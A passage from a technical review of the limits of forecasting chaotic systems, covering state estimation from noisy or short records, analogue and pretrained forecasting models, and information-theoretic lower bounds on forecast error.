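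Judd and Smith computed these sets for the Ikeda map, a chaotic map with two variables from laser physics. The sets were thin curves along the attractor, and more than half of the nine they plotted folded back on themselves. In one, the probability had two separate peaks. The second peak came from trajectories that had moved away from the true one only briefly before returning, so a few unlucky readings could have been enough to hide the difference. Uncertainty of this shape does not fit the single bell curve assumed in a Kalman filter.

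They then estimated the state from simulated readings by finding the trajectory that fitted them best. With six or more earlier readings, the typical error in the present state levelled off at about half the standard deviation of the noise. This error is smaller than the minimum estimated in earlier work using linear approximations. Judd and Smith suggest that the system's nonlinearity provides extra information about the trajectory. As the linear theory predicts, the estimates were spread along the contracting direction at the start of the window and along the growing direction at the end.

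The best-fitting state is only one member of the set, and its future may be very different from that of the true state. Judd and Smith therefore recommend forecasting with an ensemble. One way is to add new random errors to the best-fitting trajectory, treat the result as a new set of readings, fit a trajectory to them and repeat. This assumes a perfect model, which Judd and Smith (2004) call "a fiction" in *Indistinguishable states II*. Their result therefore gives the uncertainty that remains in the most favourable case.

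### When the window is too short

A finite observation window leaves uncertainty in the contracting and neutral directions too, and it may be too short to reveal the hidden variables. Liu and Xiu (2026), in *Predictability of Observables of Dynamical Systems*, propose a way to describe how this uncertainty shrinks as the window gets longer. They ask only whether the past of a measured quantity determines its future, without trying to reconstruct the hidden variables.

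Consider any two trajectories that produce identical records over a window of length T. The system has "diminishing ambiguity" if the rates of change of the measured quantity just after the window differ by at most

Ce^(−αT)

where C and α are positive constants that apply to all such pairs. If this condition holds, a rule that uses only the window can give the rate of change with an error no larger than this bound. Suppose the resulting forecast error grows at the Lyapunov rate λ. Making the window one unit of time longer then extends the forecast by about α/λ units.

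Diminishing ambiguity is an assumption, and anyone who relies on it has to check it for their system. Liu and Xiu leave it to future work to find verifiable conditions for particular classes of systems. The definition also assumes exact and continuous records, for which diminishing ambiguity often holds trivially. As they point out, if two smooth records agree over any interval, however short, they have the same slope at its end. For the Lorenz equations, whose solutions are analytic functions of time, records that agree over any interval agree forever. The length of the window therefore matters in practice because real records contain noise and gaps.

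Synchronisation is a more practical example of exponential decline. When the true x drives a copy of the Lorenz equations over a window of length T, the copy's error in y and z shrinks to at most e^(−T) times its initial size, so α is at least 1. Since λ is 0.906, each extra time unit of window extends the forecast by at least 1.1 time units. With noisy readings, lengthening the window stops helping once noise causes most of the remaining error.

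### How reconstruction amplifies noise

Takens' theorem assumes exact readings. With noisy ones, a small error in the readings can become a large error in the reconstructed state.

The weight on a spring shows how this happens. Suppose the forecaster measures its position x now and a time τ ago, each with a typical error s. The velocity v follows from

v/ω = (x(t) cos ωτ − x(t−τ)) / sin ωτ

where ω is the angular frequency. Dividing by ω gives v the same units as position. The typical error in v/ω is

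s √(1 + cos² ωτ) / |sin ωτ|

If the readings are a quarter of a period apart, this equals s. At a hundredth of a period, it is about 22 times larger, because the forecaster is computing the velocity from a tiny difference between two noisy numbers. At exactly half a period, the second reading is the negative of the first, so it contains no information about the velocity.

For the spring, the forecaster can choose a better interval between readings. This is harder in a chaotic system, because readings close together differ too little, while a longer interval means relying on older readings, whose errors grow as they are carried forward to the present.

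Estimating a hidden variable amplifies measurement noise more when the variable depends on a higher derivative of the measured one. In the Lorenz system, y depends on the first derivative of x, and z on the second. If a forecaster estimates y and z from three readings of x, spaced 0.01 time units apart, when the state is near (5, 7, 20), the noise is about 7 times larger in y than in x and about 490 times larger in z. A reading error of 0.001 therefore becomes an error of about 0.5 in z. Fitting the equations to a longer stretch of data can give much more accurate estimates.

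In *State space reconstruction in the presence of noise*, Casdagli, Eubank and colleagues (1991) used an ideal model to define noise amplification, which separates the effect of the method from that of the information. Noise amplification is the typical error of the best possible prediction divided by the size of the noise, in the limit of weak noise. Multiplying it by the size of the noise gives the square root of the error floor for a given set of readings. They found that noise amplification becomes extremely large when the dimension and the Lyapunov exponents are large enough, however one reconstructs the state. The series is then random for practical purposes, although the system is deterministic and Takens' theorem still holds.

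Choi uses states on a circle to illustrate the difference between determining a state and determining it accurately. An instrument that reports only the horizontal coordinate gives the same reading for two different states. A second instrument flattens the circle into an ellipse a tenth as tall. This gives every state its own reading, but recovering the vertical coordinate magnifies the noise tenfold. A forecaster cannot tell from the number of readings which situation applies.

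Uzal, Grinblat and Verdes (2012), in *Optimal reconstruction of dynamical systems*, turned noise amplification into a score that one can compute for any reconstruction of a measured series. The score can help in choosing how many readings to use and how far apart to space them.

### Experiments with short records

*Estimating initial conditions for dynamical systems with incomplete information* (Kolic, Sabuco and Farmer, 2022) measures how far ahead a forecaster can predict after a short window of observations. The forecaster knows the equations exactly, but each reading is a single number, the cube root of the sum of the cubes of all the variables.

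One of their two systems was the Lorenz system. The other was the Mackey–Glass equation, a model of the density of blood cells in which the rate of change depends on the density some time earlier:

dx/dt = 0.2 x(t−25) / (1 + x(t−25)¹⁰) − 0.1 x(t)

The state must include every value of x over the last 25 time units, which Kolic and colleagues represented with 50 numbers. They took one reading per time unit, so 25 readings covered one full delay.

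The method first smooths the readings to reduce noise, then runs the model from an arbitrary state until a stretch of the trajectory roughly matches the record. Finally, it adjusts the state at the start of that stretch to improve the fit. Kolic and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each system, with exact readings and with noise equal to 30% of the signal's standard deviation. They measured the horizon as the time until the squared error passed twice the climatological variance. This is a generous tolerance, because the error of a single run saturates at that level. The table gives their results converted to Lyapunov times.

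| System | Variables | Readings | Window | Horizon, exact readings | Horizon, noisy readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 3 | 50 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Mackey–Glass | 50 | 25 | 0.25 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

The forecasts reached further ahead in the system with more variables. Kolic and colleagues attribute this to its signal having much less high-frequency variation. They suggest that a system's frequency spectrum is a better guide than its dimension to how easily one can determine its state.

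They then varied the number of readings. For the Mackey–Glass equation with exact readings, the horizon rose from 2.6 Lyapunov times with 5 readings to 5.3 with 25, but only to 6.1 with 50. The error in the estimated state dropped sharply at about 25 readings. When they changed the interval between readings, the drop occurred whenever the window covered about one full delay. They explain this with the sampling theorem, by which regular readings determine a whole signal if they are at least twice as frequent as its fastest oscillation. The 25 readings then contain as much information as one reading for each of the 50 numbers in the state.

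Twenty-five readings can determine 50 numbers because the attractor has a dimension of only about 2.3. By the theorem of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli, five exact readings would typically be enough to distinguish the states on it. The search method probably needs 25 because it can also consider states off the attractor. Forecast horizons are finite even with exact readings because the method stops improving the fit once the mismatch is small enough, so they are not evidence of an error floor.

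With noise, the Mackey–Glass horizon rose steadily from 1.8 Lyapunov times with 5 readings to 3.1 with 50, with no sharp transition. In the Lorenz system, going from 5 to 50 noisy readings reduced the squared error in the present state about a hundredfold, whereas simple averaging would have reduced it tenfold. The extra readings evidently helped determine the hidden variables as well as average out the noise. The longest of these windows was about one Lyapunov time, too short to show clearly where the improvement ends.

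A good fit to the record can also be misleading. Kolic and colleagues note that with noisy readings, some wrong states may fit better than the true one. In the Mackey–Glass experiments, the fitted trajectories matched the readings much more closely than they matched the underlying states. The forecast errors were a more reliable guide to the error in the full state than the fit was, because from the end of the window onwards the error in the measured quantity was close to the error in the full state.

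Ribera, Shirman and colleagues (2021), in *Model selection of chaotic systems from data with hidden variables using sparse data assimilation*, worked with a real electrical circuit whose behaviour resembles the Lorenz system. They had measurements of two voltages, corresponding to x and z, but the third, y, was hidden, and they had to learn the equations from the data. Each test of these equations on new data needed a starting value of y, which they calculated from the rate of change of x.

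Ribera and colleagues used 1,083 test segments, each a quarter of a Lyapunov time long, so that the growth of small starting errors would not dominate the comparison between models. The best models followed the measured voltages closely and kept their errors low within one Lyapunov time. The researchers believe that the hidden variable is the main limit on how far ahead they could predict. They think it makes the parameters of the learned equations uncertain, and that this uncertainty carries over into each starting value of y and magnifies the noise. Because they had to estimate both the equations and the starting values from the same data, the experiment does not show how much forecast error would remain if the equations were exactly right.

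## How much data it takes to learn the system itself

In the experiments of Kolic and colleagues, the forecaster had few readings but knew the equations exactly. A forecaster who doesn't know the equations also needs data to learn how the system moves from one state to the next. These data, called the training record, usually cover a much longer period than the observation window. If the record is too short, forecasts go wrong even when the forecaster knows the present state exactly.

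This is model error. Knowing the equations would remove it, but a forecaster who has only the record may be unable to avoid it.

The length of record that a forecaster needs depends on what they already know about the law. Suppose they know the form of the Lorenz equations but not the three parameters. One exact reading of the state and its rates of change is then enough. At the state (5, 7, 20), x, y and z change at rates of 20, 33 and −18.33, so

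σ = ẋ/(y − x) = 10

ρ = z + (ẏ + y)/x = 28

β = (xy − ż)/z ≈ 2.67

A forecaster who assumes only that similar states have similar futures needs far more data, because the record must contain a state close to each one they want to forecast from.

### Waiting for an analogue

The simplest way to forecast from a record alone is to find an analogue, a past state close to the present one, and copy what followed it. Poincaré's recurrence theorem guarantees that a deterministic system with bounded motion eventually returns close to its starting state, but it doesn't specify how long this takes.

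Gammaitoni and Vulpiani estimate the time from a result of the mathematician Mark Kac. If a system spends a fraction P of its time in some region of states, it returns there on average once every τ₀/P, where τ₀ is the system's characteristic time. The doubling map, for example, returns to a given interval of width 0.001 once every 1,000 steps on average. On an attractor of width L and dimension D, a region of size ε contains a fraction of about (ε/L)^D of the states. The average wait for an analogue within a distance ε is therefore about

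τ₀ (L/ε)^D

The table gives this wait for a characteristic time of one day.

| Distance to the analogue, relative to the attractor's width | D = 2 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 days | 2,900 years |
| 1/10 | 100 days | 3 × 10¹⁷ years |
| 1/100 | 27 years | 3 × 10³⁷ years |

In a system with 20 dimensions, even finding an analogue (a past state close to the current one) to within half the width of the attractor takes longer than any weather record has lasted. Finding one to within a tenth of the width takes about 20 million times the age of the universe.

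Copying from an analogue at a distance ε gives the same forecast as running the exact equations from a state that is wrong by ε, so the horizon formula applies with ε as the initial error. In a record of length M, the closest analogue is typically at a distance proportional to M^(−1/D). A record ten times longer therefore extends the forecast by 2.3/D Lyapunov times, or 1.15 for D = 2 and about 0.12 for D = 20. Extending it by one Lyapunov time takes a record e^D times longer, which is 7.4 times for D = 2 and about 485 million times for D = 20.

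In 1987 Doyne Farmer and John Sidorowich proposed fitting a linear rule to several nearby past states instead of copying one of them, which reduces the error if the law is smooth. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the law and is proportional to ε², so lengthening the record extends the forecast by about twice as much as it does with copying. For D = 20, forecasting one more Lyapunov time still requires a record about 22,000 times longer, which is impractical.

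### Tides and weather

In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin and George Darwin showed that fitting 10 or 20 regular oscillations to a port's past water levels predicts later levels well. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani note that tides are in fact chaotic, and attribute the success of these forecasts to an attractor dimension of only 3 or 4. The formula gives a wait of between 11 months and 18 years at a precision of 5% and a characteristic time of one hour. The two researchers think the atmosphere's attractor dimension is most likely in the thousands.

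In *Atmospheric predictability as revealed by naturally occurring analogues* (1969), Lorenz looked for analogues, which are pairs of similar weather states. He used five years of twice-daily data on the heights of three pressure surfaces at 1,003 points across the Northern Hemisphere, and compared states from similar times of year in different years. He found many mediocre analogues but no good ones. He could still use the pairs to measure how errors grow, because the difference between two similar states acts like an initial error. For the closest pairs, this difference doubled in about eight days.

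Huug van den Dool estimated in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?* (1994) that meteorologists would need about 10³⁰ years of data to find two atmospheric states that match across the Northern Hemisphere to within observational error.

His estimate applies to copying the weather of a whole hemisphere. The weather at one place over the next few hours depends mainly on conditions nearby, so every location on every chart is an example of the same local law. Machine-learned weather models can use this, so they need only decades of data.

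### What a record can show about the attractor

A short record also limits what one can learn about a system's dimension and Lyapunov exponents. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992) derived these limits in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* by counting neighbouring data points.

The usual way to estimate a dimension is to count the pairs of recorded states that are closer together than a distance r. On an attractor of dimension D and width L, this number grows as r^D. N readings form about N²/2 pairs, of which a fraction of about (r/L)^D are closer than r. To see the power law over a factor of ten in distance, one needs at least some pairs closer than L/10, so N²/2 × 10^(−D) has to exceed one. Ignoring the factor of 2, this gives

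D < 2 log₁₀ N

The method therefore cannot give a dimension above about 6 from 1,000 readings, or above about 10 from 100,000. A value near 6 from 1,000 readings is not evidence of a six-dimensional attractor, because a system with thousands of dimensions, or pure noise, could produce the same result.

Estimating Lyapunov exponents takes roughly the square of the number of readings needed to estimate the attractor's dimension, because one has to follow the neighbours of a particular state, and close pairs elsewhere on the attractor don't help. With N readings of an attractor of dimension D and diameter L, a state has about N × 10^(−D) neighbours within L/10. To expect at least one, D must be below log₁₀ N, which is 3 for 1,000 readings and 5 for 100,000. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani similarly put the practical limit for reconstructing a system from a single measured series at a dimension of about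 5 or 6.

### What learned models achieve with long records

Most tests of machine learning on chaos use systems below that limit. Gilpin (2023), in *Large-scale statistical forecasting models reassess the unpredictability of chaotic systems*, compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated systems, each defined by a few differential equations. He trained each method separately on each system. The best methods gave useful forecasts for 14 Lyapunov times on average. One of them, NBEATS, a neural network that combines forecasts at several time scales, stayed accurate on the Mackey–Glass equation for about 22. According to Gilpin, a 1991 forecasting competition aimed at about one Lyapunov time, researchers typically reached about five before large machine-learning models became common, and later studies reported about ten.

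The best methods were large general-purpose networks with no built-in knowledge of dynamical systems. All methods improved with longer training records, and the best ones improved fastest. Reservoir computers, which pass the data through a fixed random network and train only a linear output, performed nearly as well as the best methods with about a hundredth of the training time. Gilpin's main error measure averages over the whole forecast so far, so accurate early steps partly offset later mistakes.

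These horizons are compatible with the precision limit because simulated data are far more precise than real measurements. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches 30% of the variable's typical size, a horizon of 14 Lyapunov times requires an initial error of no more than about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of that size, and 22 requires about 10⁻¹⁰. Double-precision numbers are accurate to about 10⁻¹⁶, which would allow about 35 Lyapunov times. With an instrument accurate to 0.1%, even the exact equations would give a horizon of only about six Lyapunov times from a single reading, and earlier readings would add little. The networks came closer to the exact law but did not reduce the error growth that the law produces.

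Noise in the training record is less of a problem than noise in the latest readings. The law stays the same throughout the record, so a forecaster with a suitable method can average out the noise and learn the law more accurately from a longer record. The present state occurs only once, and old readings provide little information about its position along the direction in which errors grow.

A network may fail to learn a system's law even from unlimited, exact data. In *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied how far ahead networks that forecast step by step should predict during training. They proved that settings which work well over long forecasts also work well over short ones, while the reverse is less true. But in a chaotic system, the effect of a small change in the network's settings on its forecast error grows exponentially with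 the length of the training forecasts. Training on longer forecasts therefore makes good settings more useful but harder to find. The resulting model error comes from the training method rather than from a lack of data.

### Pretrained models and short records

Since 2024, researchers have tested models that forecast a system absent from their training data, without any further training. Such a model receives a series of recent readings from the system, called the context, which has to serve as both training record and observation window. It otherwise relies on its earlier training on other data.

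*Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) tested Chronos, a forecasting model with the architecture of a language model. Its developers had trained it on about 100 billion readings from many sources, none of them a dynamical system. Zhang and Gilpin used the same collection of 135 systems and gave Chronos 512 readings of one variable at a time, covering about 17 Lyapunov times. The largest versions forecast up to about one Lyapunov time ahead. In one Lorenz example the forecast stayed accurate for more than three Lyapunov times, but forecasts from other starting states were much worse.

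The largest versions of Chronos beat every method trained on the same 512 readings except NBEATS. The systems were just as chaotic as in the earlier comparison, but NBEATS's horizon was far below the 14 Lyapunov times reached there, because the networks now saw a short record of a single variable.

An error grows only by a factor of e in one Lyapunov time, so a forecast that starts from precise data should last several times longer than that. Zhang and Gilpin nonetheless consider one Lyapunov time longer than one would expect to be predictable. Their result is impressive because the model had so little information about each system, but it does not show that the model overcame a limit set by chaos.

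They also cut the context into pieces and shuffled all but the last one. If the context was long enough, the forecasts were still better than those made from the last piece alone. Even in the wrong order, the older readings evidently gave the model some information about the system's climatology.

### Copying from the context

Chronos often finds a stretch of the context that resembles the latest readings and copies what came next. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) turns this into a short algorithm that needs no training. The algorithm compares the last few readings with every earlier stretch of the same length, picks the closest match and copies what followed it. This is analogue forecasting with delay vectors in place of full states.

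With 512 readings, copying forecast the 135 systems better than Chronos and the other pretrained models tested. The table gives average forecast horizons in Lyapunov times and noise as a fraction of each variable's standard deviation.

| Noise | Copying | Chronos | TimesFM | Time-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.17 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.10 | 1.65 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

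The short record was the main limit on the forecasts. Raising the noise tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, shortened them by less than 0.1 Lyapunov times, whereas it would have shortened them by about 2.3 if measurement precision had been the main limit. On a two-dimensional attractor, the closest of 512 states is typically about 4% of the attractor's width away, or nearly a fifth of a standard deviation if the width is about four standard deviations. Noise of 0.01 is small compared with this distance, but noise of 0.1 is of similar size and shortens the forecasts noticeably.

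Zhang and Gilpin also found that the one-step forecast error of copying fell as a power of the context length, with an exponent close to −1/D, as the recurrence argument predicts for dimension D. Chronos did better than copying when the context was short, which suggests that it also uses other methods, such as continuing a local trend.

When Zhang and Gilpin spaced the readings three times further apart, so that 512 of them would cover about 51 Lyapunov times, the horizon for copying rose from 2.15 to 4.70 Lyapunov times. The simple theory doesn't explain all of this increase, because it predicts that a record three times longer would add only about half a Lyapunov time for D = 2.

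A refined form of copying can succeed with even shorter contexts. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) describes a forecaster that needs no training and reports that, from contexts of about three Lyapunov times, its average horizon on the 135 systems is more than one Lyapunov time.

### Models trained on chaos

A model that forecasts by copying from its context has to start again when it reaches the end, so its long forecasts repeat forever, which a chaotic system never does. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) presents DynaMix, which was designed to avoid this. It has only about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 34 chaotic and cyclic systems. Given 2,000 readings from each of 54 unseen systems, it reproduced their attractors and frequency spectra better than the other pretrained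 models did. For the Lorenz system, 500 readings were often enough. Its forecasts over ten steps were about as accurate as those of the best competitors.

Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, then simplified DynaMix until almost nothing was left. In the simplest version, the next state of the forecast is

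z′ = c′ + α(z − c)

where z is the forecast's current state, c is the closest state in the context and c′ is the state that followed c. If α = 0, the rule copies the context. If α = 1, the forecast moves parallel to the recorded trajectory. If α is slightly above 1, the forecast drifts away from the recorded trajectory until a different recorded state becomes the closest, and the result can be chaotic.

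This rule did about as well as much larger models. When Hemmer and colleagues chose α to minimise the error one step ahead, it was mostly below 1, so the long-run forecasts were not chaotic. When they chose it to match the shape of the attractor, it was about 1.01 for most systems, and the Lyapunov exponents of the forecasts had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones, against 0.18 for the first method. Good short forecasts are therefore not evidence that a model has learned the system's long-run behaviour. The simple rule's success also suggests that these models depend heavily on finding close analogues, which are available only when the attractor has few dimensions.

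Training on many other systems can partly make up for a short record of the system being forecast. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, generated about 20,000 chaotic systems by altering and combining 129 known ones, and trained a network on them. It forecast 9,300 new systems more accurately than Chronos, TimesFM and DynaMix over 128 steps. With the total amount of training data held fixed, forecasts of new systems improved as the number of training systems rose from about 156 to 20,000, with fewer trajectories from each. The network was trained only on systems with three variables, but it could also use 512 readings to forecast an equation for a flame front, which has a variable at every point in space.

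*Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) sets an even harder task, forecasting several Lyapunov times ahead from a context of about one. The system has had little chance to return near its present state in such a short time, so a forecaster has to rely mostly on knowledge from outside the context.

Over long forecasts, Panda's output tends towards the mean. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found that Panda predicted several cycles of a model food chain accurately but could later drift to a constant value. At long leads, the mean is the best single-number forecast under squared error, so settling on it is a mistake only if the context could still support a better forecast. Zhang and Gilpin describe the same behaviour in TimesFM and Time-MoE as a failure. The context did support a better forecast in one of their Lorenz examples, where Chronos followed the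 true trajectory closely from the same 512 readings while the other models quickly flattened out.

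## A lower bound on error that holds for every forecaster

Imprecise instruments, hidden variables and short records limit forecasts in different ways, but entropy measures the effects of all three in bits. It also gives a lower bound on error for forecasters who state probabilities.

### Entropy and mutual information

In information theory, observing an outcome of probability p provides −log₂ p bits of information, so rarer outcomes provide more. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, illustrate this with coins. Heads from a fair coin provides one bit, while heads from a coin that always lands heads provides none. The entropy of a quantity Y is the average over its possible outcomes y:

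H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

This is the uncertainty of a forecaster who knows only the climatology. The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once the forecaster has the information set Z. To calculate it, one takes the entropy of Y among all occasions with the same Z, then averages over the values of Z. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information:

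I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The conditional entropy is zero if Z is the exact state of a deterministic system, and the mutual information is zero if Z is independent of Y.

Suppose an instrument gives the first ten binary digits of the state of the doubling map, and the forecaster wants to know which eighth of the interval a later state will be in. The first three digits of the later state determine the eighth. All eighths are equally likely, so H(Y) is 3 bits. Up to seven steps ahead, the forecaster knows all three digits and the conditional entropy is zero. It rises to 1 bit at eight steps, 2 bits at nine and 3 bits at ten, where the forecast is no better than climatology. Between seven and ten steps, the mutual information falls by one bit per step, which is the map's Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy.

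### The floor for probability forecasts

Logarithmic loss is a way of scoring forecasts that state probabilities. If the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability q, the loss is −log₂ q. Let p be the true probability of each outcome given Z. Writing −log₂ q as −log₂ p + log₂(p/q) and averaging gives

expected loss = H(Y | Z) + E[D(p ‖ q)]

where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. As in the decomposition of squared error, the first term is a floor that doesn't depend on the forecaster's method, and the second is model error. Only the true conditional distribution reaches the floor.

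In the earlier example with a reading of 0.3, the doubling map was equally likely to be at 0.80 or 0.28 four steps later. A forecaster who gives each value a probability of 50% loses one bit, which is the lower bound. A forecaster who gives 0.80 a probability of 80% loses 0.32 bits half the time and 2.32 bits the other half. The average is 1.32 bits, so the model error is 0.32 bits. A forecaster who is certain of 0.80 has an infinite expected loss.

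Always forecasting the climatology gives an expected loss of H(Y), so no method can improve on it by more than I(Y; Z). Timothy DelSole established this identity in 2004 in research on climate predictability, and *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) works out its consequences for forecasting in general. One consequence is that averaging, rounding or otherwise compressing the data can never reduce the minimum expected loss.

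If Y and Z follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the lowest possible squared error is 2^(−2I) times the climatological variance, so each bit of information halves the typical error. This rule can fail badly for other distributions. For example, an exact record of z in the Lorenz system provides a lot of information about x but doesn't improve a single-number forecast of x.

When the mutual information is close to zero, the choice of error measure matters less. Catt uses Pinsker's inequality to bound how far the conditional distribution can be from the climatology. With 0.01 bits of information, for example, knowing Z changes the probability of any given event by less than 0.06 on average.

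### What a shorter window costs

Divide the forecaster's record into recent readings R and older readings O. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Y; R, O) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; O | R)

The last term is a conditional mutual information, the information the older readings add for a forecaster who already has the recent ones. Shortening the window to R raises the lower bound by exactly this amount.

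For the doubling map with a ten-digit instrument, older readings add no information, so a window that leaves them out loses nothing. In the Lorenz system, a forecaster with an exact record of z can forecast the sign of x with certainty from one old reading of x. Both signs are equally likely without that reading, so a window that leaves it out loses one bit of information.

The information can fall and then rise again as lead time increases. In one of Catt's examples, a monthly series with random shocks and a strong yearly cycle, the latest reading provides roughly 0.2 bits of information about the next month, almost none about the sixth month ahead and roughly 0.7 bits about the twelfth. A forecaster who also used the reading from six months ago would have roughly 0.7 bits about the sixth month ahead, because that reading was taken exactly a year before the month being forecast.

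### Yes-or-no events and Fano's inequality

Many forecasts must be yes or no, so the natural measure of error is how often they are wrong. For each value of Z, the best forecaster chooses the more likely answer, and its chance of being wrong is the probability of the other answer. Averaging this probability over Z gives the lowest possible error rate.

Suppose there are two equally likely observations. After one of them the event has a probability of 0.1, and after the other 0.4.

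| Observation | Probability of the event | Best forecast | Chance of error | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0.469 |
| B | 0.4 | No | 0.4 | 0.971 |
| Average | 0.25 | | 0.25 | 0.720 |

The lowest possible error rate is 0.25. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on it from the conditional entropy alone. For a yes-or-no event E, any forecaster's error rate P satisfies

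h(P) ≥ H(E | Z), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here h(P) has to be at least 0.720, so P is at least about 0.20. The bound is valid, but no forecaster can reach it. Because h is a curved function, the average of two entropies is lower than the entropy of the average probability. The bound equals the minimum only when the chance of error is the same after every observation. (A simpler version of Fano's inequality, which Catt gives, subtracts one bit from the entropy. It is useless for yes-or-no events, whose entropy is never more than one bit.)

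Martin Hellman's inequality limits the minimum error rate to at most half the conditional entropy, or 0.36 here. *Limits to extreme event forecasting in chaotic systems* (Yuan and Lozano-Durán, 2024) narrows the range of possible values for this minimum by using Rényi entropies. The second-order Rényi entropy, which replaces h(p) with −log₂(p² + (1 − p)²), gives the narrowest range in the family, here 0.22 to 0.31. The paper's first preprint equated the Fano bound with the minimum error, but the published version distinguishes the two.

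In the example, the observation provides 0.09 bits of information but doesn't reduce the error rate, because "no" is the best answer either way. If the penalty for a miss is three times that for a false alarm, however, the forecaster should answer "yes" after observation B, and the observation reduces the expected penalty by 40%. Yuan and Lozano-Durán include such penalties in all their formulas, since failing to forecast a hurricane is worse than forecasting one that doesn't arrive.

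### Splitting the error into three shares

Yuan and Lozano-Durán use the minimum error to divide a model's error rate by cause. Let P_min be the lowest possible error rate with a given information set. The three shares are

imprecise initial conditions: P_min(all variables)

unobserved variables: P_min(observed variables) − P_min(all variables)

suboptimal model: P(model) − P_min(observed variables)

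They add up to P(model), the model's error rate. In the first line, the forecaster measures every variable, but with limited precision. The other two causes of error are then absent, so any remaining error comes from imprecision.

A short observation window has no separate share of the error. If a longer record would have revealed the hidden variables, the error counts towards the hidden variables' share. That share could even be negative, because several rough readings of one variable may contain information that a single rough reading of every variable doesn't.

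They tested the split on the Rössler system with a = b = 0.1 and c = 14. Its variable z usually stays close to zero but occasionally rises to a sharp peak. They defined an extreme event as z being at least three standard deviations above its mean. They simulated 10,000 time units and, to represent limited precision, sorted each variable's values into cells a tenth of a standard deviation wide. They compared three information sets: the present value of z, the present value of z with two earlier ones, and the present values of all three variables. For each of the first two, they trained decision trees, simple models that forecast through a series of yes-or-no questions, with at most eight questions in each tree.

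The trees came close to the minimum error using only the present value of z. When they used three values of z, their error was clearly above the minimum for those inputs at lead times shorter than 0.4 time units, about a fifteenth of one circuit of the attractor. So a model can be almost optimal with one set of inputs and still have room to improve with a more informative set.

At a lead time of 0.075, the tree that used only the present value gave false alarms in 0.6% of cases and missed events in 0.3%. Events filled 2.24% of the time, so a forecaster who always said "no" would have been wrong in 2.24% of cases. The tree's error rate was about 40% of that. (The paper prints 0.3554, which doesn't follow from its own table.)

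As the lead time increased, the unobserved variables quickly became the main source of error in both cases, while imprecise initial conditions contributed little. However, an exact, continuous record of z would determine the other two variables and reduce their share of the error to zero. Between peaks, z is so small that nearly all its values fall into the same cell. The large share therefore comes from hidden variables and limited precision together, although the split assigns it to hidden variables alone.

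The other test used Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional flow driven by a force that varies as a sine wave. At the test's Reynolds number of 100, the flow has occasional bursts in which viscosity turns much more energy than usual into heat. Dissipation at least 1.5 standard deviations above its mean counted as an event. The forecaster observed only one number, the strength of one large-scale pattern in the flow.

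The minimum error was above zero even at a lead time of zero, because the forecaster didn't observe the dissipation itself. It fell to its lowest point at a lead time of 2.8 times the flow's characteristic time, then rose towards the climatological level. Energy takes about that long to pass from the large pattern to the small scales where viscosity acts, so the pattern predicts dissipation in the near future better than it indicates dissipation in the present. Weighting a miss two or three times as heavily as a false alarm lowered the minimum error relative to climatology, but Yuan and Lozano-Durán caution that other systems may behave differently. In both the Rössler system and the flow, rarer and more extreme events were harder to forecast.

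### How much each input contributes

A forecaster choosing instruments also needs to know which variables would lower the minimum error if measured. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting*, divide the information that inputs provide about an outcome into three kinds. Redundant information is available from any of several inputs, and unique information from only one. Synergistic information is available only from several inputs together. For example, seeing one of two tossed coins doesn't help you tell whether they landed the same way up, but seeing both does.

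These contributions add up to the mutual information I, and for a continuous quantity the error of any forecast is at least

c × 2^(−I)

where c depends on the error measure and on the entropy of the outcome. Each bit therefore halves the bound, whichever kind of information it is. A forecaster can drop all but one of a group of redundant inputs without raising the bound, but dropping one of a synergistic pair loses all the information that the pair provides jointly.

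Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán applied the method to simulated turbulent channel flow, to forecast wall friction from velocities measured in two planes parallel to the wall. When the planes were well apart, the velocity along the channel in the plane nearer the wall provided unique information. When both planes were close to the wall, their information was largely redundant, and either one gave forecasts of similar accuracy. Different velocity components were synergistic, and forecasts improved when the model received them together.

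### Similar events with different limits

An error floor is an average over many occasions, and individual events can be much easier or harder to forecast. Vela-Martín and Avila (2024), in *Large-scale patterns set the predictability limit of extreme events in Kolmogorov flow*, measured this variation with a perfect model. They took 8,192 independent states of the flow, again at a Reynolds number of 100, and made 8,192 slightly different versions of each by adding small random disturbances. They then simulated all 67 million versions for 20 Lyapunov times.

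They forecast the enstrophy, the average squared rotation rate of the fluid, which is proportional to dissipation in this flow. For each starting state and lead time, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble distribution and the climatology. The average over all starting states is the mutual information, so each individual value measures how much information a forecaster has on that occasion.

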